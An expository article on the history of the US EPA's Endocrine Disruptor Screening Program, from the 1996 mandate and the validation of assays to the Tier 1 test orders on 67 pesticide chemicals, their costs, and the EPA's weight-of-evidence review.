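# The EPA Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program and the throughput of tiered testing

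## The 1996 mandate and the two-tier design

In 1996 the US Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to screen pesticides for effects on human hormones. The agency published its first judgments in 2015, on 52 chemicals, and recommended longer confirmatory tests for 18 of them. By early 2021 it had ordered those tests for two.

The EPA set up the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program in August 1998. An endocrine disruptor is a chemical that mimics, blocks or otherwise disturbs the action of hormones. Tier 1 of the program is a set of fairly short tests that show whether a chemical can interact with the estrogen, androgen or thyroid system. Tier 2 consists of long animal studies that show whether the interaction does harm, and at what dose. The figures for 2015 and 2021 come from *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides*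 (2021), an evaluation by the EPA's Office of Inspector General.

### How a chemical can disturb hormones

Hormones are chemical signals that glands release into the blood. Cells elsewhere in the body respond if they have a matching receptor, a protein that the hormone binds to. Humans have more than 50 hormones, which regulate blood sugar, metabolism, growth, reproduction and brain development. Estrogens and androgens (testosterone is an androgen) come mainly from the ovaries and testes and control the reproductive system. Thyroid hormones regulate metabolism and are essential for brain development.

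In its final report, EDSTAC (1998), the Endocrine Disruptor Screening and Testing Advisory Committee, which designed the program for the EPA, described how a sex hormone acts. The ovary or testis makes and secretes the hormone. In the blood, some of it is free and some is bound to a carrier protein, and only the free hormone can enter a cell. It then passes into the nucleus and binds to its receptor. Two hormone-bound receptors pair up and attach to DNA, which switches on a gene, and the cell makes the protein that the gene encodes. A single type of hormone may control 50 to 100 genes in a cell.

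A foreign chemical can interfere with any of these steps. If it fits the estrogen receptor, it may switch the receptor on as estrogen would. A chemical that occupies the androgen receptor without activating it blocks testosterone from binding. Other chemicals change how much hormone a gland makes, how the blood carries it or how fast the body breaks it down, all without binding to a receptor. Chemicals can interfere with thyroid hormones in the same ways.

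The effect of a hormonal disturbance also depends on when it occurs. Adults have feedback controls that raise production when a hormone runs low and cut it when there is too much, so mild disturbances tend to even out. In a fetus, these controls are less developed and hormones are helping to form organs. In males, for example, testosterone from the fetal testis induces the formation of the reproductive tract. A small disturbance during fetal development can have lasting effects. A quick test that doses young or adult animals for a few days may therefore miss damage that begins before birth.

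### Section 408(p), clause by clause

Congress wrote the mandate into the Food Quality Protection Act, enacted on August 3, 1996, as section 408(p) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In the U.S. Code it runs to seven paragraphs:

- Paragraph (1) gave the EPA until August 1998 to develop a screening program using "appropriate validated test systems" and other relevant science. Validation means showing that a test is reliable and relevant enough for regulatory use. The program had to determine whether substances may act in humans as natural estrogen does, or have any other endocrine effect that the head of the agency chose to designate.
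- Under paragraph (2) the EPA had to implement the program by August 1999, after public comment and a review by outside science advisers.
- Paragraph (3) holds the core duty: the agency "shall provide for the testing of all pesticide chemicals". That covers active ingredients and also inert ones, the other substances in a pesticide product. The EPA may add a non-pesticide if its effect could add to that of a pesticide and a substantial population may be exposed to it.
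- Paragraph (4) allows the agency to exempt a substance that it expects to have no estrogen-like effect in humans.
- Paragraph (5) says that the EPA "shall issue" test orders. A test order obliges a manufacturer or importer to run the tests and submit the results within a reasonable time that the agency sets. If a registrant (the company that holds the pesticide's license) fails to comply, the EPA must move to suspend its sales, and the suspension becomes final after 30 days unless the company complies or an affected person asks for a hearing.
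- Under paragraph (6), when testing finds that a substance has an endocrine effect on humans, the EPA must act "as appropriate" to protect public health, with whatever legal powers it has elsewhere.
- Paragraph (7) required a report to Congress by August 2000, with the findings of the screening and recommendations for further tests and action.

All three dates apply to the program as a whole. Congress set no deadline for running the hormone tests on any given number of pesticides. It did set a schedule in the neighboring subsection of the same act, which covers the legal limits for pesticide residues in food. The EPA had to review 33 percent of the existing limits within three years, 66 percent within six and all of them within ten, and Congress let courts review a failure to keep to the schedule.

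The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act, which became law three days later, extended the program's reach. Under the U.S. Code section *Estrogenic substances screening program*, the EPA "may" also test substances found in sources of drinking water if a substantial population may be exposed to them. The provision allows the EPA to test industrial chemicals and contaminants unrelated to pesticides, but does not require it to test a minimum number.

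### From human estrogen effects to three hormone systems

The EPA convened EDSTAC in October 1996, with members from industry, federal and state agencies, water suppliers, environmental and public health groups, and research. It held nine public meetings and finished its recommendations in July 1998. Discussions about forming the committee had begun before Congress passed the two laws, and EDSTAC cited this as part of the reason it went beyond the chemicals, hormones and effects that the laws covered.

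EDSTAC recommended going well beyond the 1996 mandate by adding the androgen and thyroid systems to estrogen, and effects on wildlife to effects on humans. It also wanted the EPA to try testing six kinds of mixture, including gasoline and the contaminants in human breast milk. It counted about 87,000 chemicals as candidates because it included industrial chemicals, cosmetics, food additives and nutritional supplements. Before any testing, the EPA would sort these chemicals using existing data. About 25,000 polymers could wait, because molecules of that size rarely cross biological membranes. At most 1,000 chemicals had enough data to skip one or both tiers. That left roughly 62,000 to consider for Tier 1.

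EDSTAC conceded that screening and testing 62,000 chemicals was probably neither possible nor necessary, and proposed working through them in phases, starting with the highest priority. It did not specify the number of phases, how long each should last or how many chemicals each should cover, and the law did not set a rate for the work either.

The agency adopted most of the scheme in a notice of August 11, 1998, *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* (1998), and added the details that December in *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program; Proposed Statement of Policy* (1998). It later restated its reasons for covering three hormone systems and wildlife in the Federal Register notice *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023). Estrogen, androgen and thyroid hormones are among the best studied in vertebrates, and together they affect reproduction,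 development and growth. Harm to wildlife can give early warning of risks to people, and there was already strong evidence of endocrine disruption in wild animals and fish. The 2023 notice separates the agency's "obligations", which the statute imposes, from its "commitments", which the agency chose to take on. Androgen, thyroid and wildlife effects are all commitments.

EPA's list of chemicals was much shorter than EDSTAC's. The agency published this "universe" of chemicals in November 2012, according to its *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024). The EPA Office of Inspector General estimated that the two 1996 laws covered about 10,000 chemicals in the universe and reported that 1,315 of them were pesticides as of December 2020.

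The widening had good scientific grounds, but it required more validated tests, because each added hormone system and group of animals needed its own. For example, a program confined to estrogen effects in humans would not have needed the tadpole assay or the Hershberger assay, which were among the eight that EDSTAC proposed for Tier 1. The first tracks the development of tadpoles into frogs, a process that thyroid hormone drives, and the second tests for androgen effects in rats.

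### Why two tiers

The first argument for tiers is cost. EDSTAC wanted Tier 1 assays to be "inexpensive, quick, and easy to perform". Three of the eight on its list use cells or tissue outside the body, and the three rodent assays take between 3 and 20 days. Tier 2 would by default put a chemical through five studies: a two-generation study in rodents, life-cycle studies in fish and in mysids (small shrimp-like crustaceans), and reproduction studies in birds and amphibians.

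Whether screening first saves money depends on the cost of the screen and the share of chemicals it flags. If screening one chemical costs *c*₁, its full tests cost *c*₂ and the screen flags a share *p* of chemicals, then screening first costs an average of *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂ per chemical, compared with *c*₂ for testing every chemical in full. Screening first is therefore cheaper if *c*₁ is less than (1 − *p*) × *c*₂. In 2015 the EPA flagged 18 of 52 chemicals, so *p* was about 0.35, and the screen saves money if it costs less than about 65 percent of the full tests. The same calculation applies to laboratory time and the number of animals used.

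The tiers also differ in the errors they permit. A screen can miss a harmful chemical (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive), and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. EDSTAC chose to make Tier 1 sensitive, with few false negatives, and to tolerate a level of false positives that it called acceptable but did not specify. Tier 2 was meant to keep both kinds of error low, so a negative result in Tier 2 overrides a positive result in Tier 1. A chemical that passes either tier goes into what EDSTAC called the "hold box", where it needs no further testing unless the law, the available tests or the evidence about it changes. In a companion notice of December 1998, the EPA described Tier 1 as a way to identify chemicals that are *not* likely to interact with the hormone systems.

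EDSTAC's members also disagreed about how to define an endocrine disruptor. Some held that a chemical qualifies only if it causes adverse effects, since hormone levels rise and fall all the time in healthy animals. Others wanted the word "adverse" left out because they thought any change above background during a key stage of development might lead to subtle disease years later. The committee settled on a description that includes the word. The tiers reflect the same distinction. Tier 1 detects interaction with hormone systems and Tier 2 tests for harm, so a Tier 1 positive alone does not make a chemical an endocrine disruptor in EDSTAC's sense.

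The two-tier design works only if flagged chemicals go on to Tier 2. A screen can reasonably tolerate false alarms if a better test follows, but without that test, nobody can tell which flagged chemicals are false alarms. Regulators also cannot do much with a Tier 1 flag, because Tier 1 was not designed to establish the relation between dose and harm needed to set a safe limit. Meanwhile, the chemical can stay on the market under section 408(p), which provides for suspending a pesticide when a company disobeys a test order but not when the EPA has issued no order.

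EDSTAC largely took the move from Tier 1 to Tier 2 for granted. It wrote that a chemical with a positive Tier 1 result "will enter" Tier 2, and it asked the EPA to set the criteria for moving between tiers before any screening began. It worked out in some detail how to rank chemicals for entry into Tier 1, but acknowledged that it had no explicit recommendations on which chemicals with positive results should go on to Tier 2 first.

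A company could bypass Tier 1 by volunteering a chemical for Tier 2 directly, and a chemical that had already been through a two-generation reproduction study could skip most of the Tier 1 screen. EDSTAC expected pesticides used on food to qualify, because other rules already required such studies of them. Many of the chemicals that Congress cared about most had therefore already been through the expensive Tier 2 test or something close to it.

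### What it meant to "implement" the program

The EPA maintains that it met its deadlines. In the 2023 Federal Register notice, it argued that implementation began with the 1998 notice, before the August 1999 deadline, and that it sent the report to Congress on time in August 2000. The statute does not specify the steps of implementation or when it ends, so the agency treats it as "an ongoing activity". It also lists the duty to test all pesticide chemicals as ongoing, and says it is obtaining the data through its ordinary reviews under the pesticide law.

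The EPA Office of Inspector General wrote in 2021 that the law "requires the EPA to test all pesticide chemicals" and that the responsible office had not implemented that provision after 24 years. The complaint in *Alianza Nacional de Campesinas v. EPA*, filed in December 2022, goes further. As quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2023), it alleges that the agency "has yet to implement" the screening program at all and has not begun endocrine testing for about 96 percent of registered pesticides.

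The two sides rely partly on different paragraphs of section 408(p). The EPA has a fair argument on paragraph (2), since Congress set a date for starting and none for finishing. Paragraph (7) is harder to reconcile with the EPA's position. Congress expected the August 2000 report to contain findings from the screening, which suggests that it expected some screening by then. The EPA's report still described the tiers as an approach the agency "will use". In 2009 the EPA itself presented the two tiers as its way of carrying out "the statutory testing requirements" of section 408(p), which is close to what the critics say the section contains.

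Two facts count in the agency's favor. First, it regulated some pesticides for their hormonal effects outside the program. By its own count, endocrine effects were the basis for regulating 79 of the 1,095 pesticides it reviewed under the pesticide law between August 1999 and September 2009. Second, paragraph (1) calls for "validated" tests, and none of the assays EDSTAC proposed for Tier 1 had completed validation when it reported in August 1998, a year before the implementation deadline.

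## Validating the tests and choosing the first chemicals, 1996 to 2009

The EPA issued its first test orders on October 29, 2009, more than thirteen years after Congress passed the law, mainly because the tests had to be validated first. Toxicologists already used some of the assays EDSTAC had proposed, but manufacturers would hire contract laboratories to run them and send in the results. The EPA could not compare those results unless different laboratories got the same answer from the same test.

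In 1999 the EPA promised to validate nine Tier 1 assays within two years, according to *Failure to Launch* (2022), Maffini and Vandenberg's critical history of the program. Validation took until about 2008.

### From draft protocol to guideline

In validation, an assay counts as reliable if laboratories can reproduce its results and as relevant if what it measures bears on the effect of interest. To establish both, the EPA followed a framework from a committee of federal agencies that coordinates the validation of toxicity tests. It described the process in a Federal Register notice, *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program; Establishment of an Endocrine Disruptor Methods Validation Subcommittee* (2001):

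1. Draft protocol: the EPA reviews the literature on an assay and writes initial instructions for running it.
2. Prevalidation: laboratories try out the instructions, and the EPA refines them until other laboratories can follow them.
3. Trials in several laboratories: each laboratory runs the same protocol, and the EPA compares the results.
4. Peer review: the EPA compiles the evidence, and outside scientists judge the assay.
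5. Final guideline: the EPA publishes the version that manufacturers have to use.

The trials included both chemicals that scientists expected to interact with the hormone systems and chemicals that they did not, according to the EPA's (2009) announcement of the finished set of Tier 1 assays, known as the battery. An assay that reacts to every chemical would fail on the second group. For assays that other countries also wanted, the EPA relied on trials run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members agree on common test guidelines.

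### One assay that passed and two that did not

The female pubertal assay, in which young rats receive a chemical around the time of puberty, went through all five steps, and EPA's assay status table lists the studies. A literature review appeared in 2000. One contract laboratory then checked that it could run the protocol and tried it at several doses. Another ran it on a range of chemicals, dosing the rats from day 22 after birth to day 42 or 43. A study published in 2007 examined how food intake alone affects puberty in rats, which was important because a chemical that only makes rats eat less might delay puberty without acting directly on hormones.

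Three more laboratories ran the comparative trials. In October 2007 the EPA compiled the evidence in its *Integrated Summary Report for Validation of a Test Method*, and outside reviewers used it to assess the assay's validity. In March 2008 the agency's Scientific Advisory Panel, a group of outside scientists who advise it on pesticides, reviewed the whole proposed battery. The final guideline came out in October 2009, nine years after the literature review.

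The sliced testis assay failed at the second step. A laboratory incubated slices of testis with a chemical for four hours and measured the testosterone they produced. In its fact sheet, *Steroidogenesis (Sliced Testes)*, the EPA called the assay rapid and inexpensive and said its results seemed to agree well with those of other tests. The agency had an optimized protocol and a prevalidation plan by August 2003. Battelle, a research contractor, ran one of the prevalidation studies between January and March 2004 (Johnson and Feder, 2005, *Sliced Testis Assay Prevalidation*).

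In the peer review report on the replacement assay, the EPA wrote that the earlier assay's results varied too much and that it could not distinguish a chemical that blocks testosterone production from one that simply poisons cells. In June 2005 the agency's outside advisers on validation sent the EPA Administrator a consensus recommendation to stop work on the assay. The EPA accepted it before any comparative trials had begun.

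The agency replaced the testis slices with H295R, a line of human adrenal cancer cells. *Assays Under Consideration* explains that these cells could also reveal chemicals that increase hormone production. The change meant starting validation again. The OECD published its *Multi-Laboratory Validation Report of the H295R Steroidogenesis Assay* in July 2010, nine months after the EPA announced the battery.

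A third assay stalled without being formally rejected. It would have covered the sensitive fetal period by exposing pregnant rats to a chemical and following their offspring through lactation. The EPA status table lists a literature review, a study plan from January 2002 and no later work, and it gives the assay's tier as a question mark. The 2009 battery did not include this assay or any other rodent assay with exposure before birth.

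### The advisory committees

When EDSTAC disbanded in 1998, the EPA set up a task force of federal agencies, chemical companies and environmental and health groups to coordinate validation, according to its page *Program Development*. In October 2001 the agency replaced the task force with the Endocrine Disruptor Methods Validation Subcommittee (EDMVS).

EDMVS brought the work under the federal law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a chance for the public to comment. The EPA planned for 25 members, who would meet up to six times a year. They would advise on protocols and study designs before the laboratory work began, and also on the results. Their advice reached the agency through a parent council.

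In June 2004 the Endocrine Disruptor Methods Validation Advisory Committee (EDMVAC) took over the work of EDMVS. It was a full committee and wrote to the Administrator directly, as it did about the testis slices. The EPA also asked it which assays should make up the battery, according to the agency's *EDSP Chronology*. An assay could pass its own trials and still add too little to the others. The EPA took a 15-day assay in adult male rats through trials at three laboratories and peer review, and then left it out of the battery.

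The committees made weak assays easier to catch, and the testis assay is the clearest example. They also lengthened the process. The EPA gave three bodies the same advisory role within six years and did not announce how it would organize peer review until July 2007.

### The lawsuits

On August 3, 1999, the statutory deadline for implementing the program, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and six other organizations, including the United Farm Workers and the Breast Cancer Fund, sued the EPA in the federal district court for Northern California. The complaint covered several duties under the pesticide laws, and one count, later numbered Count Six, concerned the endocrine program.

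The parties resolved that count in a *Settlement Agreement* filed in January 2001. The EPA admitted no fault and promised to use "best efforts" to meet a series of dates. The EPA timeline and the history by Maffini and Vandenberg show whether the agency met them.

| Step | Date in the settlement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First list of chemicals, for public comment | December 31, 2002 | June 2007 |
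| Validation of all Tier 1 assays except the frog assay | December 31, 2003 | About 2008 |
| Validation of the assay in pregnant rats | December 31, 2003 | Not completed by 2009 |
| First required tests with "certain" Tier 1 assays | December 31, 2003 | October 2009 |
| First required tests with "certain" Tier 2 assays | December 31, 2004 | None by 2009 |

Missing a date had few consequences. The EPA had to notify the plaintiffs and send them a report every six months with the reasons for the delay and a new estimate. If the plaintiffs objected, the two sides had to negotiate, and if that failed, the plaintiffs could go back to court. The agreement ruled out contempt of court as a remedy and let the EPA add or drop assays. The plaintiffs also promised not to seek earlier dates.

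NRDC and the EPA settled NRDC's other claims in a consent decree, which a court can enforce. The court approved the decree in September 2001 over the objections of pesticide and chemical trade groups. The endocrine agreement, by contrast, was "not directly legally enforceable", as NRDC (2001) acknowledged in its announcement. The Center for Food Safety's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022), from the later lawsuit over the program, overstates the force of the endocrine dates by calling them court-imposed.

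The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and three individuals later sued the EPA. The district court granted the agency summary judgment because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case. The Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling on September 5, 2008, in *Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2008). Neither court decided whether the EPA had broken the law.

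To have standing, a plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. The three individuals had not named any pesticide on food that raised the risk of hormonal effects at the legal residue limits. The court found no economic injury because they had given no evidence of what they spent on food. It considered their general worry about pesticides insufficient. The two organizations could not rely on members who lacked standing, and the EPA's refusal of a petition for new rules was not in itself an injury.

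Under this reasoning, the plaintiffs needed evidence that a particular pesticide disrupts hormones at legal levels to prove physical harm, but the screening program was supposed to help produce that evidence. NRDC, which took part as a friend of the court, argued instead for "informational standing", under which the injury is the lack of information that the law entitles people to have. The judges declined to consider this argument because the plaintiffs themselves had not raised it.

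NRDC also cited the unfinished program in challenging a June 2008 EPA pesticide decision. The law calls for an extra tenfold safety margin for children, which the agency may reduce in some circumstances. NRDC argued that the EPA could not reduce it until the endocrine screening was complete. The Second Circuit rejected that argument in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2011), so the EPA could keep making pesticide decisions before the screening was finished. The court did set aside part of the 2008 decision on other grounds.

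### How the EPA chose List 1

EDSTAC had wanted the EPA to rank chemicals using data on their effects as well as on exposure. Hardly any data on hormonal effects existed for most chemicals, so the agency looked for a cheap way to get some. In 1999 it studied an automated cell test for binding to hormone receptors, but outside advisers judged the method too unreliable for routine regulatory use. The EPA was also developing computer models to predict binding from a molecule's structure, but in 2001 these still needed validation.

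The list was due in December 2002, but that month the EPA instead published a proposed method for choosing 50 to 100 chemicals by exposure. It finalized the method in September 2005. According to the agency's *First List of Chemicals for Tier 1 Screening*, the method considered four ways people might encounter a pesticide's active ingredient: food, drinking water, use around the home and exposure at work. An ingredient qualified if it appeared in all four, or in three that included food and work. This rule selected 58 active ingredients. A similar rule, based partly on whether monitoring had found the chemicals in people's bodies, added nine inert ingredients with high production volumes.

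The draft list of June 2007 had 73 chemicals. The EPA removed four of them because changes in their use had eliminated one or more routes of exposure. It dropped two others, azinphos-methyl and fenvalerate, because their uses had ended or would end before Tier 2 data could arrive in 2012. The EPA published the final list of 67 in April 2009 and warned against reading it as a list of known or likely endocrine disruptors.

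Vogel (2005), in *Perils of paradigm*, criticized this approach before the list existed. He argued that some endocrine disruptors have larger effects at very low doses than at high ones, so exposure is a poor guide to hazard. He also argued that the EPA needed data on effects to decide which chemicals to collect such data on. His first point is sound, but the EPA can choose by exposure without assuming that common chemicals are more hazardous. If the hazards of two chemicals are equally unknown, it makes sense to start with the one that more people encounter.

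The choice affected how much the EPA could learn from each chemical on the list. Suppose, for illustration, that a screen correctly flags 90 percent of the chemicals that interact with hormones and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. If 10 of 100 chemicals interact with hormones, the screen flags 9 of them and 18 others, so a third of the flags are correct. If the agency had used prior evidence to pick 100 chemicals of which 40 interact, the screen would flag 36 of them and 12 others, and three-quarters of the flags would be correct. A list chosen without regard to suspected hormone activity may therefore leave more false positives for Tier 2 tests to rule out.

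According to PETA's history of the program, the EPA found signs of possible interaction with the endocrine system in 32 of the 52 chemicals it finished screening. The screening results alone cannot show how many of those were false alarms.

A clearer drawback was that the rule favored pesticides used on food, which had already been through the most animal testing, so screening them overlapped with what the agency already knew. PETA told the EPA in 2007 that data already existed for most of the chemicals on the draft list. Laboratories had even used several of them as positive controls during validation because they were known to trigger a particular assay. The EPA had said in 2005 that it might defer such chemicals, but it kept these because none had been through the full battery. The agency eventually concluded from information it already had that 14 of the 32 chemicals with signs of interaction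 posed no risk.

### Was validation a reason or an excuse?

The legal case for validating the tests first is strong because the statute calls for validated tests. The trade groups that fought the 2001 consent decree argued that it would force the EPA to make decisions without "sound science". A manufacturer could have made the same argument, with better support in the statute, against a test order that relied on an unvalidated assay. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness took this view more bluntly in *NRDC's Anti-Science, Anti-Animal Agenda* (2008), accusing NRDC of having "little patience for science".

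There is also a good scientific case for validating the tests first. If the EPA had ordered tests with the sliced testis assay in 2003, the results would have varied widely and would not have distinguished poisoned cells from blocked hormone production. Companies would have paid for those tests, and the agency might have had to order them again.

The Center for Food Safety makes the opposing argument, that validation became a reason to wait. Its argument is mainly about the years after 2009, when the EPA turned to developing newer assays, but parts of the earlier record also support it. The settlement referred to starting with "certain" Tier 1 assays, so the parties did not assume that the whole battery had to be ready. The assays were ready at different times. One version of the EPA's status table lists an OECD guideline for the uterotrophic assay, a test for estrogen effects in rats, but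 shows no completed validation for two other assays. Because the EPA waited for a full battery, it could not issue the first test order until the slowest assay was ready.

The EPA had reasons to wait for the full set of assays before ordering tests. The assays cover different ways of disturbing hormones, so a negative result on one does little to predict results on the others. Ordering tests piecemeal would also have meant going back to the same companies several times. Still, a positive result in the uterotrophic assay would have been useful by itself, at least for deciding which chemicals to screen first.

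Validation also explains little of the delay in tasks that did not depend on it. The EPA took more than six years from the first proposal to the final list to choose 67 chemicals using exposure data, though it had little reason to hurry while it had no tests to order. It issued the first order 19 months after the Scientific Advisory Panel reviewed the battery in March 2008. It spent part of that time finishing its procedures for the orders, including rules on how companies would share the cost of testing. It had published the first draft of those procedures in December 2007, four years after the date set in the settlement for the first Tier 1 tests.

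## How Tier 1 screening worked and what it found, 2009 to 2015

The EPA sent 762 test orders between October 2009 and February 2010 for the 67 chemicals on List 1. In each order, the agency asked a company for the results of 11 assays. It published its first judgments on June 30, 2015. Fifteen of the chemicals had dropped out by then, and the EPA recommended 18 of the remaining 52 for Tier 2.

### The 11 assays

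Five of the assays use cells or cell extracts, and six use live rats, fish or tadpoles. The descriptions in the table come mainly from EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Announcing the Availability of the Tier 1* (2009). The prices, in 2025 dollars, come from EPA's list of pesticide study costs (2026).

| Assay | What receives the chemical | What the laboratory measures | Hormone system | Cost |
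|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estrogen receptor binding | Extract of rat uterus | How strongly the chemical binds to the receptor | Estrogen | $33,600 |
| Estrogen receptor activation | Human cell line | An enzyme that the cells make when the receptor switches on a gene | Estrogen | $34,400 |
| Androgen receptor binding | Extract of rat prostate | How strongly the chemical binds to the receptor | Androgen | $34,300 |
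| Steroidogenesis | Human adrenal cancer cells (H295R) | Output of testosterone and estradiol, the main estrogen | Estrogen and androgen | $25,100 |
| Aromatase | Preparation of a human enzyme | How well the enzyme still converts androgens to estrogens | Estrogen | $42,900 |
| Uterotrophic | Female rats without ovaries, or immature ones | Weight of the uterus | Estrogen | $59,400 |
| Hershberger | Castrated young male rats | Weight of five tissues that depend on androgens | Androgen | $65,700 |
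| Female pubertal | Intact young female rats | Age at puberty, reproductive organs, thyroid | Estrogen and thyroid | $139,700 |
| Male pubertal | Intact young male rats | Age at puberty, reproductive organs, thyroid | Androgen and thyroid | $144,600 |
| Amphibian metamorphosis | Tadpoles | Hindlimb length, stage of development, thyroid tissue | Thyroid | $118,200 |
| Fish short-term reproduction | Adult fathead minnows | Eggs laid, an egg-yolk protein, sex characteristics | Estrogen and androgen | $160,200 |

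The cell assays can show how a chemical acts, for example by binding to a receptor, but they reveal little about what happens to it in a body, where the liver may destroy it or convert it into something more active. In animal tests, the way the chemical is given also matters. The preferred method in the uterotrophic assay is to inject it under the skin, so that it reaches the uterus before the liver has processed it. In the pubertal assays, laboratories give it by mouth, and it passes through the liver first.

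The EPA designed the assays to be interpreted together. For example, if a chemical delayed puberty in both male and female rats but had no effect in any cell assay, the EPA would probably conclude that it acts on the hypothalamus and pituitary, the parts of the brain that control the ovaries and testes.

The EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Tier 1 Battery of Assays* shows two weaknesses in the battery. Only three assays cover the thyroid system, and all three use live animals, so no cell assay is available to show how a chemical caused a thyroid effect. The EPA also expects three of the assays to detect chemicals that block the estrogen receptor, but it tested no such chemicals during validation.

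### Cost, time and laboratory capacity

The EPA estimated in October 2012 that the 11 assays cost $637,184 per chemical. The estimate appears in *Tier 1 Screening of Certain Chemicals Under the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program*, a filing the agency needed to keep collecting the data. A journal article had put the cost at $544,397 in 2010 dollars. CropLife America, the pesticide makers' trade association, said the EPA's estimate was 15 percent below real costs, which would put them at about $750,000.

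At the prices in the table, the battery costs about $858,000, and the six animal assays account for four-fifths of that. The cell assays are inexpensive, as EDSTAC had asked, but the battery as a whole is not.

A company had 24 months from receiving an order to hire a laboratory, get EPA approval for any protocol changes, run the tests and write up the results, although the rat assays themselves last only days or weeks. It could ask for more time if it had unusual problems with the testing.

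The EPA issued all the orders within about four months, which put pressure on laboratories. Testing 52 chemicals in full meant 104 pubertal studies with deadlines close together. The quality of the work seems to have held up. *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program*, a presentation by two EPA officials on the day of the release (Cowles and Dix, 2015), reported that the agency had reviewed 504 assays and rejected only three, one fish assay and two pubertal assays.

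Laboratory capacity became a bigger concern later. Exponent (2024), a consulting firm, warned that laboratories would have trouble scheduling some Tier 1 assays. It added that they had not run the pubertal assays regularly since List 1 and so had no recent data on untreated rats, which they use to judge whether a difference between dosed and undosed animals falls within normal variation. Laboratories have little reason to stay practiced in these assays when a program orders tests in one large batch and then stops for years.

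### What a company could do with an order

A company had 90 days to say how it would respond. The form had a separate line for each assay, so the company could mix its answers. It had these main options:

- It could run the assay, normally through a contract laboratory.
- It could form or join a consortium with other companies that had received orders for the same chemical.
- It could offer existing data in place of the assay.
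- It could argue that the order did not apply to it, or ask for an exemption because the chemical was unlikely to act like estrogen.
- The maker of an active ingredient could cancel its registration. The maker of an inert ingredient could stop producing it, or stop selling it for use in pesticides.

Companies formed a consortium for most chemicals that had more than one manufacturer. By October 2012, EPA counted 30 consortia with 213 participants, while single companies were testing the other 22 chemicals. Consortium members usually divided the cost by market share. The average consortium had seven members, so an equal split of EPA's cost estimate would be about $90,000 each.

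Cost sharing gives companies an incentive to wait until others have paid. To counter this, the EPA planned to send "catch-up" orders for 15 years to any company that started selling a List 1 chemical after the first round. The company could rely on the consortium's results only if the consortium agreed or the company had offered to pay a fair share.

The use of existing data caused more disagreement. In principle, the EPA accepted two kinds of data in place of a Tier 1 assay. The first was results from a test that does the same job, such as a receptor test in a different cell line. The second was broader evidence of effects that hormones might explain, including published research and the animal studies companies had already submitted to register their pesticides. Either way, the company had to explain why the data could replace the assay.

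The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness had asked for a firmer rule that would exempt a company whenever it supplied equivalent information. In its *Response to Comments on the Public Review Draft* (2009), EPA kept the discretion to decide case by case. It also refused to search for existing data before issuing orders, arguing that manufacturers are responsible for showing that their products are safe and know their own data best.

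Companies later complained that the EPA had been too strict about accepting existing data in place of new tests, and that some of the testing was duplicative. Preparing a submission of existing data took an estimated 278 hours per chemical. The review totals partly support the complaint. If companies had run every assay on all 52 chemicals, the EPA would have had 572 to review. It reviewed 504, so existing data and waivers could have replaced at most about one assay in eight. Being strict made some sense, because a missing assay makes the others in the battery harder to interpret. But most of these chemicals were food pesticides that had already been studied extensively in animals, and more of those studies might have been adequate substitutes for new assays.

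### From 762 orders to 52 chemicals

The EPA addressed each order to one company about one chemical, so a chemical with many manufacturers generated many orders. Cowles and Dix gave the breakdown:

| | Active ingredients | Inert ingredients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders issued | 237 | 525 | 762 |
| Chemicals covered | 58 | 9 | 67 |
| Chemicals that left the pesticide market | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Chemicals tested | 50 | 2 | 52 |

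EPA issued an average of about four orders for each active ingredient and 58 for each inert ingredient. The nine inert ingredients therefore accounted for more than two-thirds of the orders, but only two of them went through testing. Anyone who judged the program's progress by the number of orders would greatly overestimate how much it was learning.

The seven inert ingredients left Tier 1 screening because most of their manufacturers chose to give up the pesticide market. A company that did so had to stop selling the chemical for pesticide use within six months of the order and bar buyers by contract from using it in pesticides. This was an easy choice for a company with other customers, because it could keep selling the chemical for other uses.

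EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP) Tier 1 Assessments* describes all 15 chemicals dropped from screening as canceled or discontinued and no longer in use. That description is too broad for the seven inert ingredients, because manufacturers only had to remove them from pesticides. People may still encounter them in other products, and the program produced no hormone data on them.

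The eight pesticide cancellations are harder to interpret. A bill of more than $600,000 could have persuaded a company to drop a product with low sales, but companies also retire pesticides for other reasons. Either way, exposure to these pesticides fell, but the EPA learned nothing new about their effects on hormones.

### How the EPA judged the results

The law did not specify how many positive assays make a chemical a concern, and the assays often give conflicting results. The EPA therefore judged each chemical by the weight of evidence, combining all the test results and other relevant data under stated criteria.

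The EPA released draft criteria for moving chemicals to Tier 2 in November 2010 and took comments for 90 days, mostly from the chemical industry. Senior EPA scientists also reviewed the draft. The agency announced the final guidance on September 28, 2011, in *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program; Weight-of-Evidence Guidance Document; Notice of Availability* (2011), about a month before the first test results were due. EDSTAC had wanted the criteria in place before any screening began, but the EPA finished them almost two years after it started.

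Cowles and Dix described the steps of the review. Scientists first evaluated each assay separately. The EPA's human health division took nine of them, and its wildlife division took the fish and frog assays. A committee then compared their conclusions across chemicals so that a given change in uterine weight, for example, would count the same way for every chemical. Next, staff wrote an assessment of each chemical, covering the estrogen, androgen and thyroid evidence in turn. A second committee checked these assessments, and a final round of revision led the EPA to reconsider its recommendations on two chemicals.

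In 2013 the Scientific Advisory Panel advised the EPA to give little or no weight to hormonal effects that appear alongside overt toxicity, because weight loss, for example, may by itself delay puberty in a rat. This advice probably affected many of the results. The signs of overt toxicity the EPA looked for included deaths, tremors and abnormal swimming, and in some cases a 10 percent weight loss in a mammal was enough by itself.

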